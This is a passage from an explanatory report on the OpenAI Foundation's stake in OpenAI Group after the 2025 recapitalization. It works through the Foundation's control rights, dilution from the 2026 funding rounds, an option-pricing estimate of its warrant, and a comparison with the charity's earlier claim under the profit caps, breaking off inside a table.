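# The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI: how to judge whether charitable ownership spreads the gains from AI

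## How a charity came to own part of OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation is a US charity that controls and partly owns OpenAI Group, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, OpenAI, Inc. In October 2025 it took its present name and exchanged its older claims on the company's profits for 26 percent of the company's shares and a right to receive more later. These interests were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), reported that this makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets.

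Who owns OpenAI matters because the company is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI (2024) defined as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than humans. Its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. At present, businesses pay much of what they earn to workers as wages. If software did most of the work, more of that money would go to the software's owners, and people with no shares would have no direct claim on it. A charity that holds a large part of a leading AI company, and spends the proceeds on the public, would give those people an indirect claim.

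This argument depends on the returns from AI going to the companies' owners. If they do, it matters whether one of those owners is a charity. But competition between AI companies might push prices so low that customers get most of the gain and shareholders get little, and governments might tax the profits.

### What a share carries

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and it usually carries both economic and control rights. Economic rights are a claim on the company's value, which the holder can receive through dividends (profits the company distributes) or by selling the share at a higher price. Control rights are the power to choose directors and veto major decisions. The US securities regulator's guide *Stocks* lists rising prices, dividends and votes together as reasons to buy shares, since an ordinary share combines all three.

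A company's founding documents can separate economic stakes from control. One holder may then have a large economic stake and no say over who sits on the board, while another appoints the whole board but would get little from a sale. OpenAI's nonprofit has held some mixture of the two since 2019, and most of the argument over its restructuring was about how much of one it should give up for the other.

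### From laboratory to capped profit

OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) established it as a non-stock corporation in Delaware, so it had no shares for anyone to own. The directors of such a charity are accountable for pursuing its purpose, and the state's attorney general can act on behalf of the people that purpose covers. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

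OpenAI (2015) said it aimed to build "value for everyone rather than shareholders". Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. Its backers committed $1 billion, but in its 2024 history, OpenAI reported only $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, along with computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft's Azure and Google.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that progress depended on very large amounts of computing power, and they estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. Donors would not supply that much, and investors would want a return. So the nonprofit set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn up to a ceiling and the nonprofit would own everything above it (OpenAI, 2019). If the venture succeeded, OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe them.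 On that expectation, this first plan for sharing the gains from AGI would give the public by far the largest share.

The nonprofit also kept control of the subsidiary through its board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The subsidiary raised a little over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and by the end of 2024 more than 300 million people used it every week, most of them for free. The board used its control to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days.

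### The plan to end nonprofit control

In September, Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was working on a plan to turn its core business into a for-profit benefit corporation. The nonprofit's board would no longer control the business, but the nonprofit would continue to exist and own a minority stake. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, and OpenAI published its reasoning on 27 December.

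The plan depended on a fairly new legal form, the public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named purpose. The law gives directors a good deal of discretion in doing so. In July 2026 a Delaware court held that PBC directors who approve a change of control need not get the highest value for shareholders, the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reported. In that case, the board of a company that lends to international students had approved a deal that raised two lenders' combined stake from 25 percent to nearly 85 percent.

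So the form protects directors who put the purpose ahead of the share price, but does much less to compel them to do so. Members of the public cannot sue over directors' failure to balance competing interests. Under the statute, only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company can sue, or a smaller holding worth at least $2 million if its shares trade on a national exchange. A PBC also does not have to give away any of its profits. A charity gets money from one if it owns shares or if the company chooses to donate.

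In December 2024 OpenAI argued that it needed the change to raise money. Large companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and investors on that scale wanted "conventional equity", meaning ordinary shares with no cap on returns. OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, and left the nonprofit unable to do much beyond controlling the business. Under the plan, the PBC would "run and control" OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would receive shares at a valuation set by independent advisers and hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

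Under the plan, the nonprofit would have given up control and its claim on profits above the caps in exchange for ordinary shares. Press reports in January 2025 put their value at about $30 billion. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had objected to the plan, converts this to between 9 and 19 percent of the company. The range is wide because OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to a reported $340 billion in the funding round then under way.

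### The reversal and the closing

Opposition grew in the spring of 2025. On 9 April, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) dropped the most criticized part of its plan, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control of the business and also become a large shareholder in it. OpenAI replied to the petition on 15 May in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta, which accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

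Explanations of the decision differ slightly in tone. OpenAI credited conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general, while the Delaware Department of Justice wrote of "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

The May plan did not restore the profit caps. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but made less sense with many strong AI companies. Everyone would hold ordinary stock instead. The plan kept the December plan's conventional equity, which investors had asked for, but dropped its proposal to remove the nonprofit from control. This suggests that raising capital had never strictly required the nonprofit to give up its authority, even if investors might have preferred that.

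In September, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, promised on its behalf in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. On 27 October OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California. The next day Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection, and OpenAI completed the exchange, which it calls the recapitalization. A new agreement with Microsoft took effect at the same time and, as Fortune reported, lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from the two companies' 2019 partnership.

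OpenAI valued the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion and, in a joint statement with Microsoft (OpenAI, 2025), valued Microsoft's at about $135 billion. Given the division of ownership at closing in OpenAI's *Our structure*, both figures imply that the whole company was worth roughly $500 billion, with about $235 billion belonging to the other shareholders.

| Holder at closing, 28 October 2025 | Share of the company | Approximate value |
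|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The last row covers many holders. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* names the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital among them, and says Altman reportedly took no shares in the new company.

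These percentages are for a single day and can change. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5 percent instead of 27. It fell through dilution, which happens when a company issues shares to new investors and each existing holder's percentage shrinks, even if the holder sells nothing. The Foundation's ordinary shares can be diluted in the same way.

Its control rights do not shrink in this way, because they come from a separate class of shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors for as long as it holds Class N stock. At closing, Microsoft owned slightly more of OpenAI than the Foundation did but could not appoint any directors. Appointing directors earns the Foundation no money, so it has to fund its grants from its economic rights.

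### OpenAI's case for the structure

OpenAI defends the result by arguing that ordinary shares let the company raise the money that frontier AI now requires. In May 2025, Altman put that at hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. OpenAI also says that the company and the charity have the same mission, that the charity chooses the company's directors, and that the charity gets richer as the company does. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to limit the risks from AI and make the most of its benefits.

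The point about timing has some force, because a claim on profits above a very high ceiling might have paid nothing for many years, whereas a charity with ordinary shares can in principle sell some and start spending. The point about growth is weaker than it sounds, because every shareholder gains when the company grows. On the percentages at closing, each $100 rise in the value of the existing shares adds $26 to the Foundation's holding, $27 to Microsoft's and $47 to that of employees and other investors. The nonprofit also stood to gain from the company's success under the old arrangement, which gave it all of the profit above the caps.

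Altman also argued in his letter that putting capable AI in everyone's hands is one of the most direct ways of fulfilling the mission, since people use it for medical questions, for learning and at work. That may well be a larger benefit than anything the Foundation's stake provides. But someone who gets good advice from ChatGPT gains the same amount whether a charity or a pension fund owns the company, so this benefit is no reason to think that the stake spreads the gains.

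### The claim to test

OpenAI says the Foundation's shares and warrant put the Foundation in line to become the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of the company's success. The warrant is a contract that entitles the Foundation to "significant additional equity" if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Microsoft was the largest single holder at closing, about a percentage point ahead of the Foundation, so the claim that the Foundation will be the "single largest" beneficiary is a forecast. It will come true only if the warrant pays out or Microsoft's share falls further than the Foundation's. Even then, private holders together could collect nearly three-quarters of the gains. The Foundation's own gains are also not the same as gains for "all of humanity", because the money reaches the public only when the Foundation spends it, and then only the people its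 grants help.

Whether the arrangement spreads the gains from AI therefore comes down to a chain of questions:

1. How much of the company does the Foundation own, once dilution and the warrant come into the count?
2. Was that a fair price for the profit rights it surrendered?
3. Who can enforce the promises that OpenAI made to the two states?
4. Who decides what the Foundation does with its shares and its votes, given how closely its board overlaps with the company's?
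5. How much does it pay out?
6. Who receives the money?

A charity could own much of OpenAI on fair terms and still do little for the public if it kept its shares indefinitely or spent the proceeds close to home.

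## How to work out what the Foundation owns

The value of the Foundation's shares is its percentage of the company multiplied by the value of the whole company. Valuing the warrant also requires the number of shares it covers, which OpenAI has not published. Based on public figures, the shares probably amount to 22 or 23 percent of the company and were worth about $275 billion to $290 billion at the price investors paid in November 2026. The warrant might add $60 billion to $70 billion, but that estimate is much less reliable because it depends on guesses about how the share price might move over 15 years.

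### The shares in 2025

OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at $130 billion at closing, which was 26 percent of $500 billion. The $500 billion valuation came from a sale of existing shares earlier in October 2025. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*, reported that current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock to investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank. Investors usually value private companies this way, by applying the price per share in the latest deal to every share. The buyers took about 1.3 percent of the company, and nobody knows whether anyone would have paid the same price per share for the Foundation's 26 percent.

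The price also depends on profits that OpenAI has yet to earn. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports figures from the company's audited accounts, which the newsletter writer Zitron obtained. OpenAI ended 2025 with just over $50 billion in assets, about a tenth of the October price, and lost about $21 billion on its operations that year.

The next figure comes from the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. At 31 December it held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in shares, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot. If the equity was still 26 percent of the company, the whole company was worth:

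$140.2 billion ÷ 0.26 = about $539 billion

No known deal valued OpenAI at $539 billion. The October sale valued it at $500 billion, and the next funding round, in February 2026, valued it at $730 billion. The $539 billion figure therefore looks like an appraiser's estimate, and the method is not public.

The calculation also assumes that the Foundation's percentage had not changed. If it had fallen to 25 percent, the same $140.2 billion would imply a company worth $561 billion. Microsoft's accounts can be used to check this, because dilution would have reduced Microsoft's percentage in the same proportion. Microsoft still held about 27 percent on 31 March 2026, the same as at closing, according to a summary on Bubbles of its quarterly report. That figure is "as-converted", meaning it counts securities that can turn into shares as if they already had.

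SoftBank put another $22.5 billion into OpenAI on 26 December, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI had probably already included the shares for that money in the closing count, because Microsoft's percentage held steady. If the shares had come on top of that count, Microsoft would have fallen below 26 percent, even at the October price. So 26 percent is a reasonable figure for the Foundation's stake at the end of the year.

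The OpenAI Foundation's *2024 IRS990 OpenAI* shows that the nonprofit had reported net assets of only $14.0 million a year earlier. It evidently assigned little or no value to its claim to profits above the caps. Most of the jump from $14 million to $167 billion therefore comes from swapping a claim with no market price for shares that have one. The jump doesn't measure how much richer the charity became in 2025, or show whether 26 percent was enough in exchange for that claim.

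### How dilution works

When a company sells new shares, an existing holder's percentage becomes:

new percentage = old percentage × (value before the new money ÷ value after it)

Suppose a company worth $700 billion sells $100 billion of new shares and is then worth $800 billion. A 26 percent holder who buys none of them falls to 26 × 700 ÷ 800 = 22.75 percent. The stake is still worth $182 billion, since 26 percent of $700 billion equals 22.75 percent of $800 billion, but the holder will get a smaller share of any further growth.

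A shareholder can even record dilution as a profit. Microsoft (2026) reported a "dilution gain" from the recapitalization, which made up most of its $5.9 billion gain on its OpenAI investments over nine months.

Shares granted to staff have a different effect because the company receives work for them instead of cash. If the $800 billion company gave employees new shares amounting to 2 percent of the enlarged total, the holder's stake would fall from 22.75 to 22.3 percent. Its value would also fall by about $3.6 billion, unless the grants raised the company's value by keeping people who would otherwise have left.

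### The 2026 funding rounds

On 27 February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a "pre-money" valuation (the company's value before the new cash) of $730 billion. By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion including the new cash. Once all the money has arrived, the Foundation's 26 percent stake should fall to 22.3 percent (26 × 730 ÷ 852).

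SoftBank's published figures provide a test of this. SoftBank owned about 11 percent of OpenAI after its December payment and expected to own about 13 percent after investing another $30 billion (SoftBank Group, 2026). Under the formula, dilution reduces the original 11 percent to 9.4 percent, and the new money buys 3.5 percent of an $852 billion company, for a total of 12.9 percent. Without dilution, the total would have been 14.5 percent.

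The investors are paying in stages, however, so some of the new shares may not exist yet. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion in three equal payments due in April, July and October, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company made the July payment on time.

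A further round followed in the autumn. In September, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported early talks at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more. Citing Bloomberg's sources, Deutscher (2026) wrote in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that the first $11 billion arrived on 6 November and that up to $9 billion more might follow. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $11 billion buys less than 1 percent of the company.

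| Stage | New money | Foundation's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Closing to March 2026 | none counted | 26.0% |
| First payments, April | $67 billion | 23.8% |
| SoftBank's July and October payments | $20 billion | 23.2% |
| First part of the November round | $11 billion | 23.0% |
| If the other $9 billion and Amazon's $35 billion arrive | $44 billion | 21.9% |

The table assumes that investors other than SoftBank and Amazon paid in full in April, that SoftBank made its October payment as planned, and that Amazon's remaining shares will cost the February price. The $1.25 trillion includes the new cash. The table leaves out any shares granted to staff since closing, so the true percentages are probably somewhat lower.

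At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 23.0 percent stake is worth about $288 billion and a 21.9 percent stake about $274 billion. Each percentage point is worth $12.5 billion, so a modest change in OpenAI's valuation would affect the stake's value more than these details of timing. The valuation could well change. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below internal projections.

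### Other figures in circulation

OpenAI has given one value for the stake since closing. In February it wrote that the new round had raised the stake to "over $180 billion". An undiluted 26 percent of $730 billion would be $190 billion, while $180 billion would be 24.7 percent. OpenAI may have rounded down, or staff grants may already have slightly reduced the percentage. The figure probably excludes the warrant, because counting it at its year-end value of $26.8 billion would leave only about $153 billion in shares, or 21 percent of the company. That would be hard to reconcile with Microsoft's stake staying at 27 percent.

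A more precise figure comes from a table that an investor, Sheel Mohnot, posted on X in early April. It looked like a confidential capitalization table, which lists who owns how much of a company. Parameter reported that the table gave the Foundation 25.8 percent and valued Microsoft's holding at about $228 billion. It also reported that someone appeared to have compiled the table from public information.

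Microsoft's $228 billion is 26.8 percent of $852 billion, so the table seems to multiply percentages from before the round by a valuation from after it. On that basis the Foundation's 25.8 percent would be worth $220 billion, about $30 billion too much. The SoftBank entries are also inconsistent. They show $64.6 billion invested and holdings of $99.3 billion, a difference of under $35 billion, but gains of more than $50 billion. The 25.8 percent may be a fair figure for the Foundation's stake just before the round, but it is not a good one for afterwards.

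Many people still use the figure from closing. In July 2026 Aguilar and Bracy, two members of a coalition critical of the restructuring, gave the stake as 26 percent in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. No newer official percentage seems to be public.

### What the warrant pays

OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price, and says the Foundation will receive more equity the further the share price exceeds that level when the warrant expires after 15 years. The "tenfold" rise is therefore only the threshold above which the Foundation would receive any equity from the warrant, and it would receive almost none if the share price ended just above it.

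Warrants of this kind usually settle without cash. Suppose the warrant covers N shares. At expiry the holder could buy all N at the set price and own shares worth N × the final price. To avoid needing the money, the holder lets the company keep enough of the shares to cover the bill. What remains is:

new shares = N × (1 − set price ÷ final price)

OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it uses this formula, though the formula fits the description. Paying in cash would hardly be practical. If N were a tenth of the company, the Foundation would need $500 billion to buy the shares at ten times the closing price.

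OpenAI has not disclosed N either. The blogger Mowshowitz complained in 2025, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, that nobody could tell what "significant" additional equity meant. The percentages below are illustrations that assume N equals 10 percent of the shares that existed at closing, a set price of ten times the closing price, and no dilution.

| Share price after 15 years, compared with closing | Yearly growth needed | New shares, as % of existing shares | Foundation's share | Value the warrant adds |
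|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 16.6% | 0 | 26% | nothing |
| 20 times | 22.1% | 5 | 29.5% | $0.5 trillion |
| 100 times | 35.9% | 9 | 32.1% | $4.5 trillion |

At 20 times, for example, the Foundation has 26 + 5 = 31 of every 105 shares, or 29.5 percent. Its stake could never pass 32.7 percent, however high the price went, because the warrant can't deliver more than N shares. For the warrant to ever bring the Foundation to half of the company, N would have to be at least 48 percent.

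On the same assumptions, the Foundation would overtake Microsoft once the share price passed about 11 times its closing level, if neither had sold any of its stake. In that case, OpenAI's forecast that the Foundation will be the largest single beneficiary is believable.

Dilution offsets much of this. The 2026 rounds have already increased the number of shares by about 13 percent. Even if the company never issued another share to anyone else, the warrant would only bring the Foundation back to about 26 percent, where it started, if the share price rose twentyfold. If the company instead issued new shares equal to 2 percent of the total every year until 2040, the Foundation would end up with about 17 percent without the warrant. With the warrant, it would have about 20 percent if the price rose twentyfold and 22 percent if it rose a hundredfold. The warrant may therefore do little more than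 offset some of the dilution.

New shares also mean that a tenfold rise in the company's valuation is not enough, because the test is the price of one share. At today's share count, a tenfold share price would make the company worth about $5.6 trillion, compared with $500 billion at closing. By November 2026 the share price had risen to about 2.2 times its closing level. To reach ten times that level by October 2040, it would need to grow by about 11 percent a year, down from the 16.6 percent needed at the start.

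As OpenAI describes the warrant, its payout depends only on the share price at expiry. If the shares reached 30 times their closing price in 2035 and fell back to nine times by 2040, the warrant would pay nothing.

### Are the $26.8 billion of "rights" the warrant?

The rights that the New York Times reported are probably the same as the warrant. The warrant is the only right to further shares that OpenAI lists for the Foundation, and the Times reported that the 26 percent stake doesn't include the rights. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the filing, describes the $167 billion as equity and warrants. But these are press accounts, and they may all come from the same article.

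Alternatively, the Foundation may simply have been owed $26.8 billion of shares. At the year-end valuation, those shares would amount to about 5 percent of the company, and the Foundation's true stake would have been 31 percent. OpenAI has not mentioned such a debt in anything it has published about the recapitalization, so the warrant is the better guess.

### Estimating the warrant's size from its price

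If the rights are the warrant, the $26.8 billion makes it possible to estimate N. An option-pricing formula gives the value of a right to buy one share, and dividing $26.8 billion by that value gives the number of shares. The standard one is the Black–Scholes formula:

C = S × Φ(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × Φ(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S ÷ K) + (r + σ² ÷ 2) × T] ÷ (σ × √T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ × √T

Here C is the value of the right, S the current share price, K the set price, T the years left and r the interest rate. Volatility, σ, measures how widely the price swings in a typical year. Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given number.

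If the share price at the end of 2025 is taken as 1, the set price is 9.27, because it is ten times the price at closing and the shares had risen about 8 percent since then. About 14.8 years remained. With an assumed interest rate of 4.5 percent, no dividends and a volatility of 70 percent, d₁ is 0.77 and d₂ is −1.93. The formula then gives 0.78 − 4.76 × 0.027, or about 0.65, where 4.76 is the set price discounted to the end of 2025. On these assumptions, a right to one share was worth about 65 percent of the share. The whole company was worth $539 billion, so rights worth $26.8 billion would cover 26.8 ÷ (539 × 0.65), or about 8 percent of it.

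The answer depends heavily on the volatility, which the appraisers had to assume because OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange.

| Assumed volatility | Value of a right to one share, as % of its price | Implied N, as % of the company | Foundation's share at 20 times the closing price | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 54% | 42% | 50% |
| 40% | 23% | 22% | 33% | 38% |
| 50% | 38% | 13% | 31% | 34% |
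| 70% | 65% | 8% | 29% | 31% |
| 90% | 83% | 6% | 28% | 30% |

The lower the volatility the appraisers assumed, the bigger the warrant must be, because a tenfold rise becomes less likely, each right is worth less, and it takes more of them to make up $26.8 billion. Share prices of large, established companies often have volatilities of 20 to 40 percent, while those of young technology companies can exceed 60 percent. A range of 50 to 70 percent is therefore plausible for OpenAI. That range gives an N of about 8 to 13 percent, so the 10 percent used earlier is a fair working number. But if the appraisers chose 40 percent, the warrant would be nearly three times as large as if they chose 70 percent.

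The warrant pays only after a tenfold rise, but it could be worth 65 percent of a share today because the rare payoffs would be so large. At 70 percent volatility, the formula gives it less than a 3 percent chance of paying anything. When it does pay, the share price averages about 56 times its year-end level, which would make OpenAI worth around $30 trillion. Nearly all of the $26.8 billion would then come from very unlikely, enormous outcomes, where nobody has much reason to trust a bell curve. The chance of less than 3 percent is also a pricing device and not a forecast, since the method assumes that shares grow on average only at the rate of interest.

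Appraisers may also have discounted the warrant because the Foundation couldn't easily sell it. If they discounted it by a fifth, N would be a quarter larger than in the table.

The company's accounts are of limited help. Zitron found a $41.55 billion charge in them for changes in the value of "convertible interests and warrant liability". Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* (2026) quotes the Financial Times, which was told by a person familiar with the matter that about $30 billion of the charge came from investors' convertible interests. That leaves roughly $11 billion for the warrant liability and anything else, and Zitron doesn't report who held the warrant. If the Foundation held it, the amount is puzzling, because the 8 percent rise in the share price between closing and the end of the year should have added only $2 billion or $3 billion to the value of a warrant that ended the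 year at $26.8 billion.

The same formula gives a rough value for the warrant at the November 2026 price. The value is about $60 billion if N is 8 percent and volatility is 70 percent, and about $70 billion if N is 13 percent and volatility is 50 percent. Together with the shares, that would put the Foundation's interests at around $335 billion to $360 billion, about twice the figure in the tax filing.

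### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside OpenAI and its advisers can check N or the exact set price, and it's unclear whether either adjusts over time. Warrants normally adjust when a company splits its shares, since otherwise a ten-for-one split would push the price of each share far below the set price. They don't always adjust when a company sells new shares or pays dividends. A very profitable OpenAI that paid out most of its earnings would have a lower share price than one that kept them, so the warrant might pay little despite the company's success. The Foundation would receive dividends on its ordinary shares but not on the shares under the warrant.

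The current number of shares is also private. OpenAI hasn't published how many shares it grants to employees, or whether the 47 percent that staff and investors held at closing included shares set aside for future grants. If it did, some later grants won't dilute the Foundation's stake. Outsiders don't know how the appraisers arrived at $140.2 billion and $26.8 billion.

OpenAI's filing for a stock market listing should answer many of these questions. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by capefearadvisors, says the company filed a confidential draft on 8 June 2026. US rules let a company keep such a draft private until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, and no ownership figure from OpenAI's draft seems to have come out so far. The public version would normally have to name every holder of more than 5 percent, state the number of shares, and describe any outstanding warrants.

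In July Aguilar and Bracy wrote that their coalition had asked the US securities regulator to insist on full disclosure of the risks in OpenAI's governance. The regulator was then proposing to require less from companies that list at high valuations. OpenAI now plans to list in 2027.

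## How to judge whether the charity was fairly paid

The Foundation received its shares and warrant in exchange for an older claim on OpenAI's profits, so a fair price would have equaled that claim's value. No valuation of the old claim seems to be public. On the reported terms, the exchange leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI becomes a large but ordinary technology company, and worse off if it grows far beyond any company that exists today. The price looks low unless OpenAI had promised to pay other investors very large and growing sums before the Foundation, or would have been worth much less without the exchange.

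### What changed hands

The nonprofit gave up:

- its residual claim, which was the right to all profits left over once investors and employees had reached their caps
- a separate capped stake, which it had held since 2019
- direct control over how the business was run.

The nonprofit received its capped stake as payment for assets it moved into its new subsidiary. OpenAI told California's attorney general in May 2025 that the nonprofit's board had commissioned an independent valuation of those assets at the time of the transfer. OpenAI also described the capped stake and the residual claim as the nonprofit's main charitable assets.

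In return, the nonprofit got 26 percent of the ordinary shares, the warrant, the power to appoint the company's directors, and access to the company's models, research and staff.

The restructuring also changed who can profit from AGI. Transformer reported that, under the earlier agreement, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. Microsoft's access now runs until 2032 and includes AGI. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the original restructuring plan, called this a "poignant loss" for the public. The loss is very hard to price, and the calculations below leave it out, so they may understate what the charity gave up.

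### How the profit caps worked

The best-known cap limited investors' returns to 100 times their original investment, but it applied only to the first round, in 2019. That round raised a little over $100 million, so OpenAI would have owed those investors at most a little over $10 billion.

OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later multiples to be lower. Microsoft was not in the first round, according to Fortune (2019). By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects the public evidence.

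Fortune's *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up* (2023) reported that Microsoft would receive 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its total investment of $13 billion. It would then receive 49 percent until it had made $92 billion, about seven times its investment, after which Microsoft's shares would pass to the nonprofit. OpenAI would have had to earn roughly $205 billion in profits before that transfer (13 ÷ 0.75 + 92 ÷ 0.49).

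Venture capital firms then buying employees' shares could receive up to $150 billion, according to documents seen by Fortune (2023). Adding Microsoft's $105 billion and the first round's $10 billion brings the total to about $265 billion. Mowshowitz quotes a similar figure, $272 billion, from the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, but thinks it was too low even when Levine published it. OpenAI raised much more money afterwards.

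Some later investors may have had no cap. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, wrote that every investor's payments had been capped "until recently". If some later investors had no cap, the nonprofit would have had to share the profits above the other investors' caps with them.

The caps on investors' payouts may also have been rising. In January 2023, The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI would let the caps rise by 20 percent a year. The Economist later gave 2025 as the starting date. The forum post notes that OpenAI has never acknowledged the change.

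Under this rule, caps that totaled $1 trillion in 2025 would grow by 20 percent a year, reaching $2.5 trillion after five years, $6.2 trillion after ten and $15.4 trillion after fifteen. If OpenAI were initially worth less than the caps and grew by less than 20 percent a year, its value would never reach them, and the nonprofit's residual claim would never pay anything.

### Comparing the payoffs

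Suppose that the capped claims total $1 trillion and don't grow. This assumed total is nearly four times the claims reported in early 2023, which leaves room for later investors. The charity's old claim is then worth only the amount by which the company's value exceeds $1 trillion, while its new stake is worth 26 percent of the company at any value.

| Value of the company | Old claim | 26 percent stake, before the warrant |
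|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $49 trillion | $13 trillion |

The two claims are equal when V − 1 = 0.26 × V, where V is the company's value in trillions of dollars, so V = 1 ÷ 0.74, or about $1.35 trillion. OpenAI's valuation in November 2026 was slightly lower, at $1.25 trillion.

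The warrant narrows the gap only a little. If it covers 10 percent of the shares, the working figure from the previous section, it would add about $3 trillion when the company is worth $50 trillion, and nothing at $5 trillion. The Information, as quoted in the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, reported that the Foundation might get hundreds of billions of dollars in extra shares if OpenAI's value reached $5 trillion. This came from one unnamed person involved in the talks, and it doesn't fit OpenAI's own description of the warrant. Even if it is right, the new stake would be worth less than half of the old claim at that valuation.

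So the exchange gave the charity more in ordinary outcomes and less in extreme ones. This is awkward for a charity meant to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. A company worth $50 trillion, priced at 25 times its annual profit, would earn $2 trillion a year. Profits on that scale would probably mean that software had replaced a great deal of paid work, and people without shares would then need a charity's help most. The old terms would have given the charity 98 percent of such a company, compared with about a third at best under the new ones.

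There are good reasons to doubt the $49 trillion figure, though. OpenAI had warned its investors that it might reinvest all its cash and never pay out a profit, which would have left the nonprofit without a payout too. Governments might well have taxed such a company heavily. And the nonprofit's board could trade away the claim long before any payment was due, as it did in 2025.

The comparison also depends heavily on the assumed total of the caps. The two claims are equal when the company is worth that total divided by 0.74. If OpenAI owed only the $265 billion reported in early 2023, they are equal at about $360 billion. At the closing valuation of $500 billion, the old claim would have been worth $235 billion, compared with $130 billion for the new shares. If the total was $3 trillion, the new stake is worth more than the old claim until the company is worth about $4 trillion.

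### From payoffs to a price

The nonprofit made the exchange without knowing how large OpenAI would become, so a fair price has to account for every possible outcome. With OpenAI valued at $500 billion, the old claim would have paid nothing under the $1 trillion assumption, but it still had value because the company might grow.

A claim that pays only above a set level works like an option, so the Black–Scholes formula from the previous section can give a rough price. The inputs here are a company worth $500 billion, capped claims of $1 trillion, an interest rate of 4.5 percent and a single payment after 15 years. At a volatility of 50 percent, d₁ is 0.96 and d₂ is −0.98, which gives:

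0.5 × 0.831 − 0.509 × 0.164 = about $0.33 trillion

Here 0.509 is the $1 trillion of caps discounted over 15 years. The old claim would have been worth about 66 percent of the company. The last column below shows the result if the caps grow by 20 percent a year.

| Assumed volatility | Old claim with fixed caps, as % of the company | Old claim with growing caps, as % of the company |
|---|---|---|
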